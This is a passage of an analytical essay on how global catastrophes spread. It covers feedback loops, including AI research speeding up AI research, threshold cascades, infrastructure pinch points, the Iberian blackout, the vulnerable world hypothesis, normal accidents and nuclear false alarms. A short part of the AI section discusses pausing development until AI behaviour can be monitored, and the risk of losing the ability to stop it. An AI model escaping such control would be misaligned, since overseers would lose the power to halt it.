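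The Scottish island of St Kilda shows how a human group can shrink below a workable size. Its population fell from 73 in 1920 to 37 in 1928, mostly because young people left. That left fewer workers to row the boats and gather food, which gave the others more reason to leave. In 1930 the last 36 asked the government to evacuate them. But the main driver of this loop was emigration to a richer place. After a global collapse there might be no richer place, and small groups might join together instead, which would make them less vulnerable.

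Tasmania is a more encouraging case. Rising seas cut its people off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago, and although they probably numbered only several thousand, they survived until European colonists arrived. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that they lost some complex skills, such as making bone tools, because so few people were available to learn and improve them. Other researchers dispute this explanation. The survivors of a modern collapse would have less experience of living off the land, but if groups of several thousand could farm or forage, their small numbers alone would probably not doom them.

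### AI research that speeds up AI research

In the AI research feedback loop, better AI systems do more of the research, which produces still better systems. Bostrom's self-improving upload is an extreme version, in which a single mind does all the work. In the current version, AI agents write code and run experiments for human researchers.

The loop may not accelerate progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, the number of computer chips stays fixed, and doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour, then progress accelerates when r is greater than 1, with each doubling of efficiency taking less time than the one before. Progress continues but slows down if r is below 1.

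Labour is only one input, though. Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. Let α be the strength of the link from labour to research, so that doubling the labour multiplies the pace of research by 2^α. The next doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much total effort, and effort arrives 2^α times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last. The condition for acceleration becomes:

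α × r > 1

If r is 1.5 and only labour matters, α is 1 and each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before. If labour and compute matter equally, α is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 12% longer. So the same returns to research can produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how strongly compute limits research. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software and got values above and below 1.

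This model breaks down in the accelerating case. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 21% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into about two and a half years. Some limit that the model omits would have to stop the growth.

#### Evidence that the loop is running

The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, an outside evaluator that had access to the company's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR's main measure, an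 index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times for Anthropic alone and 1.4 times with models from every developer included.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (also reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

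A doubling in pace shows that the link from AI to research is strong, but not that α × r is above 1, because a single large improvement in research tools could also double the pace for a while. To show that, the pace would have to keep rising as the models improved. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a steady pace requires ever more labour, because discoveries get harder. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

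AI is still taking on more of the work of AI development, which strengthens this feedback loop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

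#### Is compute still a bottleneck?

Cotra's own calculation shows how much dependence on compute can weaken the loop. Capabilities depend on both better software and more training compute, so if compute grows at its old pace, software must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in research, as she assumes, labour has to become four to nine times as productive to achieve this, and perhaps ten times by now because the easy discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, so by this calculation a large gain in labour productivity has produced a much smaller gain in overall progress.

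Equal importance is an assumption, and a stricter bottleneck would limit output more. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where faster coding cannot make up for slow work elsewhere. If people spend half their time on coding and AI makes it instant, the other half still takes as long, so output can at most double. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence on both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because finding a better algorithm can take many experiments, even if the final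 model takes little compute to train.

AI agents and experiments both need chips, so extra AI labour can take compute away from the experiments it is supposed to speed up. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the available compute had also increased substantially, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

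METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. On the public evidence, limited compute is clearly slowing the loop but has not stopped it. Compute may also become less scarce, because better models bring in revenue that companies can spend on chips. This second loop is slower because factories and power stations take years to build.

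People could also limit such a loop deliberately. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to agree on levels of capability that they will not pass until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Rising capability would then become a reason to pause, which would help stabilise the loop. This would work only while people could still stop the process, and losing that ability is a control problem.

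### Checking that a loop is real

An analyst who classifies a link as a feedback loop should be able to draw the loop and give every step in it, with its sign, strength and duration, and say what eventually limits the growth. Rough figures are enough. Doing this often reveals that a step is missing, or is so slow that the loop would barely complete one round before the scenario ended.

| Loop | How the effect returns to its cause | Time for one round | Main limits |
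|---|---|---|---|
| Export bans | Bans raise prices, and high prices lead to more bans | Days to weeks | Food stocks, the next harvest |
| Epidemic | Each case infects others | Days | Immunity, fewer contacts |
| Greenland's ice | Melting lowers the surface into warmer air | Decades to centuries | The amount of ice |
| Small population | Losses leave fewer people to do essential work | Years to a generation | Joining other groups |
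| AI research | Better systems do more research | Months | Compute, harder discoveries, human decisions |

The loop's strength, f, also helps in applying the earlier test for this class, which is whether the harm would have stayed much smaller without the loop. "Much smaller" can reasonably be read as less than half as large, so a loop passes if its f is above 0.5. The invented loop from harvests to conflict, at 0.04, falls far short. Export bans at their 2008 strength narrowly fail too, but they might pass in the false-alarm war, when governments would have far more reason to keep their food.

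The most common mistake is to call any chain of consequences a loop. Suppose a volcano darkens the sky, harvests fail, a government falls and its hospitals close. Each event causes the next, and the last may kill more people than the first, but the chain is not a loop because the hospital closures do not cause another eruption. Phrases such as "downward spiral" and "vicious circle" make it easy to overlook that the feedback is missing.

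Vague variables can make a harm that has only spread look like a feedback loop. "Instability causes instability" describes a coup in one country that leads to riots in another, but this becomes a loop if the riots then make the first country less stable.

Growth can accelerate without a feedback loop. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up simply because Anthropic's share was rising. For example, if one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and multiplies it by ten, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold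 in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

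## Small events that set off large collapses

The false report in the false-alarm war is a small trigger because it would do little harm in calmer times. A trigger can be small because it involves little physical force, such as a gust of wind that pushes a ship off course, or because it needs only a few people, even if what they release is immensely powerful. The two kinds call for different precautions. A sturdier system can withstand the first kind, but a weapon able to kill billions would be dangerous even in a world under no stress.

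### How failures spread past a threshold

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) asked why a system can withstand shocks for years and then collapse after one no bigger than the rest. His model is a network of nodes, which can stand for people, firms or power stations. A node changes state, for instance from working to failed, once the share of its neighbours that have done so reaches a threshold, and it never changes back.

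Six imaginary banks that lend to one another are enough to show the effect:

| Bank | Partners |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | A, C, D |
| C | B, D, E |
| D | B, C, F |
| E | C, F |
| F | D, E |

Suppose bank A fails, and every other bank fails once it has lost 30% of its partners. B loses 33% of its partners, so it fails. C and D then lose a third of theirs and fail too. E and F have only two partners each and fail soon after. If the threshold is 40% instead, B survives the loss of A and no other bank fails.

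An extra connection can also stop the cascade. With the threshold back at 30%, suppose B and E start lending to each other. B now has four partners, so when A fails, B loses only 25% of them and survives. But if F fails instead of A, D and E each lose a third of their partners and fail. B has then lost half of its partners and fails too, followed by C and finally A. Someone inspecting the banks one by one would have had little reason to think F more dangerous than A.

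Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. For a node with k neighbours, this means a threshold of 1/k or less. In a large random network, a tiny shock can cause a huge cascade only if the vulnerable nodes link up across the network, which happens when:

Σ k(k − 1) × pₖ × vₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours, vₖ is the probability that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Roughly, each early failure has to cause more than one further failure, just as each case in a growing epidemic has to infect more than one person.

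Cascades die out in very sparse networks because there are too few links to carry them, and in very dense ones because a single neighbour is too small a share of a node's neighbours to influence it. Large cascades occur only between these extremes. Near the dense end of this range, with about six neighbours per node, Watts ran 1,000 trials and got one large cascade. It spread to almost the whole network, though the shock that caused it would not have looked unusual beforehand.

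Watts acknowledges that random networks are unrealistic models of most real networks, and that he lacked data on the sizes of real cascades. His model explains how a small shock could bring down a large system, but does not estimate how often this happens.

### Networks that need each other

Power stations rely on computers to control them, and the computers rely on the stations for electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks of this kind, in which every node depends on one node in the other network. A cascade goes through these stages:

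1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. The power grid breaks into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The computer network now breaks up as well. Computers outside its largest piece stop working, and so do their stations.
4. The last two stages repeat until nothing more breaks off.

A large random network whose nodes have four links on average falls apart only after losing 75% of its nodes. According to the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues, two interdependent networks of this kind fall apart after losing about 39%. They also fail more suddenly. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network breaks down gradually. In the interdependent pair, about 31% of the nodes are still working just before they all fail.

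Highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to them, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

A loss of 39% is too large to count as a small trigger, so the model fits this class only when earlier losses have already brought the networks so close to the limit that a few more failures would make them collapse. The model also assumes that a node stops working as soon as its partner does, which overstates the risk for a computer with a backup generator.

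### Moderate eruptions and a stuck ship

*Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) covers in detail Cremer and Kemp's point about smaller eruptions and critical infrastructure. Volcanologists rank eruptions on an explosivity index that goes up to 8. Research on global catastrophes has mostly dealt with levels 7 and 8, but this paper looks at levels 3 to 6. In 2010 the level 4 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was 100 times larger but cost only about $740 million in 2021 prices.

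The paper identifies seven "pinch points" where important infrastructure lies close to active volcanoes. One is northern Taiwan, where a single company makes over 90% of the most advanced computer chips. Another is the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, which at least 17 submarine cables cross. A volcano could set off underwater landslides that cut these cables, as an earthquake did in 2006, when nine cables were cut and 11 ships needed 49 days to repair them.

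These cases show that location can matter more than size for economic losses. They are much weaker evidence of a global catastrophe in the sense of mass death, though Mani and colleagues define the term more broadly, to include serious damage to human welfare on a global scale. The $5 billion lost because of Eyjafjallajökull was less than 0.01% of that year's world output. The largest loss they cite is $7.6 trillion over five years, from a model of a level 6 eruption at Mount Rainier in the United States. That is less than 2% of world output over such a period. Jehn and colleagues agree that location is important, but for direct effects such as ashfall they still consider eruptions of level 7 or 8 the most relevant to global catastrophe.

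A pinch point can also be disrupted without a volcanic eruption. On 23 March 2021 the container ship Ever Given, 400 metres long, ran aground in the Suez Canal, part of the Mediterranean pinch point, in winds that gusted to 40 knots. Panama Maritime Authority's *Marine Safety Investigation Report Grounding of MV Ever Given* (2023) found that the ship had no mechanical fault and that the canal's pilots had not asked for tugs. As the ship drifted off centre, the pilots sped up to about 13 knots to steer better, although the limit was below 9, and ordered the rudder hard to one side and then hard to the other.

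A ship moving fast beside a canal bank can swing suddenly towards the opposite one, because water pressure pushes its bow away from the near bank while suction pulls its stern in. The Ever Given swung this way and got stuck across the Suez Canal, blocking all traffic for six days. By then, 429 ships were waiting. Mani and colleagues cite an estimate that the closure cost world trade $6–10 billion a week.

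The canal authority's own investigator blamed the captain instead, according to Project Cargo Journal's *Captain's orders caused container ship Ever Given to run aground* (2021). Both investigating bodies had an interest in the outcome, since the ship was registered in Panama and the pilots worked for the canal. But both put part of the blame on steering orders that would have done little harm in open water. The canal's weakness is permanent, while the stresses before the 2008 financial crisis built up over time, but both count the same way in the test for a small trigger.

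### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the lines without doing useful work. If generators and other equipment absorb too little of it, voltage rises. That morning the Spanish grid had been oscillating, and operators took steps that calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. They had spare equipment for absorbing reactive power, but switching it on by hand took too long. Many wind and solar plants could not adjust to the voltage automatically, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive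 power than they should have.

Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to protect themselves. Each one that did so stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage up for the others:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators near Granada disconnect, with a loss of 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
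| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

This was a threshold cascade in which generators disconnected when voltage rose too high, rather than when enough of their neighbours had failed. As with the banks, the thresholds mattered. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators would disconnect. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the system's needs. Automatic defences cut off customers, as they would in a power shortage, but that could not correct the excessive voltage.

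Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, so the loss near Granada was about 1% of the total. Calling that loss the trigger is partly a matter of convenience, because ENTSO-E found no single root cause. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also blamed a series of circumstances that went far beyond the usual safety standard, under which a grid must survive the loss of any one component. The operator has an interest in that account, and Spain's deputy prime minister said that earlier action on voltage could have prevented the collapse, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

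Power returned to all of Portugal within about 12 hours and to all of Spain within 16. The outage did not noticeably affect the rest of Europe, apart from a small area of southern France. An analyst who argues that a similar outage could become a global catastrophe would need to explain why it would spread across many countries and why nobody could restart the grid for months.

### When a few people are enough

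In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mix of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a history in which anybody could have made a nuclear weapon at home. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

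According to his hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
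- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger from small groups depends on how easy the technology is to use and how much damage each use does. A single successful group could endanger civilisation if one use could kill billions, but it would take hundreds of people if each use destroyed one city. Bostrom finds that plausible when the means are easy enough to get, because in a large population somebody will be willing to do almost anything. The other vulnerabilities he describes do not depend on small groups. They include strong incentives for powerful states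 to strike first, and slightly harmful acts by very many people.

His general remedy is much stronger global governance and policing, including constant surveillance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation is not fixed. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some people, so surveillance could enlarge the group it was meant to control. Ćirković's main illustration is a character in a novel, which gives a reason to test the idea but little evidence for it.

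Many of these scenarios fail the test for a small trigger because they do not require a system under stress. A weapon that could kill billions in a healthy society is one example. The analyst should then classify the link by whatever spreads the harm, such as a feedback loop, and record separately how few people could start it.

### Adding up many small chances

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World*, with exponentially growing technologies, give a formula for this kind of risk. If each of n groups has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year, the probability of at least one catastrophe in T years is:

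P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ

With 1,000 groups and a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for each, the chance in one year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over ten years it is 63%. If the technology gets cheaper and the number of groups doubles every two years, the yearly risk climbs quickly:

| Years from the start | Groups | Chance of a catastrophe that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 33% |
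| 8 | 16,000 | 80% |
| 10 | 32,000 | 96% |

Shovelain and Turchin conclude that the risk could go from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", perhaps starting in the 2020s. Their paper is an unfinished draft, with the authors' queries still beside some equations. In one graph, the number of groups should double every two years but instead grows by a factor of about 2.7, so the risk rises too fast. Shovelain and Turchin also note that a smaller disaster might come first and halt the technological progress that a larger one would need.

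The formula assumes that the groups act independently. Suppose instead that the danger is concentrated in one year out of ten, perhaps because a new technique spreads before anyone has made it safe. If each group's chance is 1 in 1,000 in that year and zero in the others, the average is still 1 in 10,000. But the average yearly risk of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, because the catastrophes would tend to happen in the same year. Imitation raises the risk, because p increases if one attack inspires others.

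Equal capability is a more serious assumption, because someone may estimate p from the most capable groups and apply it to all of them. Differences in capability barely change the total risk if the average is correct. If ten groups each have a 1% chance and the other 990 have none, the average is still 1 in 10,000 and the total risk is about 9.6%. But if only ten of the 1,000 could cause a catastrophe, and each had a chance of 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk would be 0.1%, about a hundredth of the original figure. The number of people who own some equipment or have taken a course is therefore a poor measure of the risk. The number of groups that could carry out every step is more useful, and governments could watch ten such groups far more easily than a thousand.

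### Would another trigger have done the same?

When a small event sets off a disaster, it is natural to want to prevent events like it. That helps little if another of the same size would soon have had the same effect. If suitable triggers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the stress lasts another D years, the chance that a replacement would have come along is:

1 − e^(−λD)

If another trigger is likely to occur before the stress passes, reducing the stress is better than preventing a single trigger. Otherwise, preventing the trigger may be enough.

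The best-known argument of this kind concerns the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary responded by attacking Serbia, and within weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. One view is that rival alliances, an arms race and rigid war plans had made a general war so likely that any crisis could have started it. In 2003 the political scientist William Thompson argued for a version of this view, in which the structure of rivalries between the powers made a suitable trigger likely to appear.

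Thompson was answering Richard Ned Lebow, who had argued in 2000 that Franz Ferdinand's murder was much more than a pretext. Franz Ferdinand had opposed war with Serbia, so his death both removed an obstacle to war and gave Vienna a reason for it. An equally violent incident with a different victim might not have had the same effect. Lebow also thought the conditions for war had come together partly by chance and might soon have changed.

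Europe went through four serious crises between 1905 and 1913, about one every two years, without a general war. German generals feared that Russia would be too strong to defeat once it finished rearming in 1917, so without the Sarajevo assassination the danger might have lasted about three more years. If crises had continued at the same rate, the chance of another one starting the war in that time was 78% if any crisis would have been enough, or 26% if only one in five would have been. The four earlier crises count against the higher figure, though tension may have been greater by 1914. Another trigger was probably less likely than people often assume, but easing the rivalry would have reduced the danger from every possible trigger.

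The Iberian blackout is an easier case. Enlit World reports that a Spanish government inquiry found voltage fluctuations in the days before it, and the first loss was only about 1% of demand. Another loss at about the same time could probably have caused the blackout too, so it makes sense that ENTSO-E recommends better voltage control and protection settings for the whole system. For the Ever Given, how much the particular mistakes mattered depends on the period considered. They mattered that day, since the canal authority's investigator said that several similar ships had passed safely shortly before. But thousands of ships use the canal every year, and another would probably have blocked it eventually.

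### Most shocks come to nothing

A fair objection is that this analysis works backwards from collapses to their triggers. Generators fail, ships run aground and governments quarrel all the time, and the system nearly always recovers. The international system has survived every nuclear false alarm so far. Connections between systems often help them recover too. After the Iberian blackout, power from France and Morocco helped restart the Spanish grid. Even the First World War killed around 1% of humanity, well below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

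This is a good reason to expect the next small shock to do little harm, but a weaker reason to think that a system is safe. In Watts's trials near the dense end of the range, 999 out of 1,000 shocks did not set off a large collapse. If a real system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing at each shock, it has a 90% chance of surviving 100 of them. A collapse rate that high would look implausible only after the system had survived about 3,000 shocks in a row, and had stayed the same throughout. Few systems that matter to the whole world have been through that many serious shocks in their present form.

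## Technical errors and accidents

The false report that starts the false-alarm war could come from a broken part, a tired operator or a satellite in perfect working order. All of these count as technical errors, but they need different remedies:

- A component fails, as when a chip wears out. A spare helps, and so does a check that catches bad output.
- An operator slips, for instance by skipping a familiar step. Interlocks, which block a dangerous action until conditions are safe, help more than a reminder to be careful.
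- A calculation is wrong. Every part works, but the design depends on a false number or leaves something out. A spare is useless here because it contains the same mistake.
- Parts that all work interact in a way that nobody expected. This is the likely reason NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The legs jolted the landing sensors as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up.

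### Are some accidents inevitable?

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee, or cannot see as it happens. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part quickly changes others, with little slack.

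A system that is either complex or quick to fail, but not both, is manageable. A university is complex, but its problems develop slowly enough for people to fix them. A dam can fail fast, but its engineers know roughly how it would happen. A nuclear plant is both complex and quick to fail, so its operators may have minutes to understand something they have never seen before. Perrow called the accidents that result from this combination "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

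Perrow argued that adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires rapid central control, and it is hard to organise for both. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear weapons.

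Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied hazardous operations with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations put safety first, build in backups, let junior staff act on what they see, and study their own mistakes. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan as saying that the school does not assume people are perfectly rational, but believes a well-designed organisation can make up for their failings.

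Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both Perrow and the Berkeley group in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing. The Berkeley group's examples therefore lack the properties that worried Perrow, and do not refute him. But Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove the hazard, simplify the design or add slack.

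Perrow's theory is also hard to test, as Nathaniel Cooke notes in an introduction to disaster research, because no number of years without an accident could refute the claim that one will eventually happen.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Sagan tried to test the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory. The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accident with the weapons had ever caused a nuclear explosion. He still found a long series of near misses.

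During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. The guard shot at it and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

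The crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 fits Perrow's point about safeguards even better. The bomber was monitoring the early-warning radar so that commanders would know if an attack had destroyed it. A crew member had put cushions over a heating vent, and they caught fire. If the aircraft had hit the radar station and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have seen the same signs of attack that the flight was meant to confirm or rule out.

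Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He added a political reason for pessimism, that organisations hide their errors or blame individuals for them and so learn less than they should.

### Four false alarms

| Alarm | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | Software simulating a Soviet attack reached the live displays | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
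| 3 and 6 June 1980, United States | A faulty chip changed the number of missiles in routine messages | The sensors showed nothing, and the displays contradicted one another |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reflecting off clouds probably looked like missile exhaust to a satellite | The duty officer doubted that an attack would start with five missiles |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | Radar operators apparently did not know about a Norwegian research rocket | Its path led away from Russia |

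In 1979, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, was testing software on its warning computers when a simulated attack appeared on the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, traces the alarm to the software test and shows that nobody could reproduce the fault. After the alarm, a separate test facility opened at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO. Blaming a careless operator would have overlooked a cheaper precaution, a separate test computer, which NORAD had requested before the alarm but been refused for lack of funds.

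Sources disagree about when a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The number fits 1980 better, because the faulty chip in that incident was replacing zeros with twos.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains how the chip caused an alarm. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip made the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, show two missiles, and 18 seconds later many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD had no screen showing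 what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error.

The command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, but an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault and set off another alarm, and the crews ran to their bombers again. A chip had failed, but the failure could cause an alarm only because of the message format, so NORAD changed the format and added a screen.

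Hart and Goldwater judged that "the total system worked properly" because people caught the machine's mistake. GAO was less reassured, telling Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It also found that year that false events were continuing despite the repairs.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 seems to have happened without any equipment breaking. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the geometry. Soviet satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, high clouds and a satellite lined up, and the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. The Soviet Union later added a satellite with a different view.

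Petrov's decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war. Chatham House, a British policy institute, reports that he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and that ground radars did not confirm an attack. Nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether the alert had already gone to the General Staff. Soviet policy was probably to retaliate only after seeing signs that an attack was under way, so his superiors might have waited even if he had believed the satellite warning.

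Accounts of Russia's 1995 alarm over a Norwegian rocket differ even more. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. It also quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who rates it 3 out of 10. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached President Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the opening of his "nuclear briefcase" the day after. Norway had sent Russia a letter about the launch five weeks earlier, but it apparently did not reach the radar operators. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, so the main failure was in passing on the letter.

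The record supports Perrow's prediction that new kinds of failure will keep appearing, but it does not establish that one of them must end in catastrophe. In the American cases, the most useful protection was a second set of sensors that did not depend on the faulty part, and a few minutes to consult it. This supports Perrow's recommendation to loosen the coupling, which a policy of rapid launch undermines.

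### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that could heat more nitrogen until the air burned around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report in 1946, a year after the first test.

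They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The burning could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Even with pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen, the losses were always greater, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the least favourable temperature. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and another source of energy loss widened the margin. They still recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

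A different calculation went wrong in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which feeds fusion, but treated lithium-7 as almost inert. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Both the larger yield and the winds contributed to the exposure.

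The ignition report used the safer kind of calculation because it calculated a limit under pessimistic assumptions, while the Bravo designers needed a best estimate. But pessimistic numbers do not protect against leaving out a whole reaction, as the Bravo designers did. Toby Ord has pointed out that physicists got one of these two thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but they are a good reason for any risk estimate to include the chance that the safety argument itself is wrong.

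### Counting laboratory accidents

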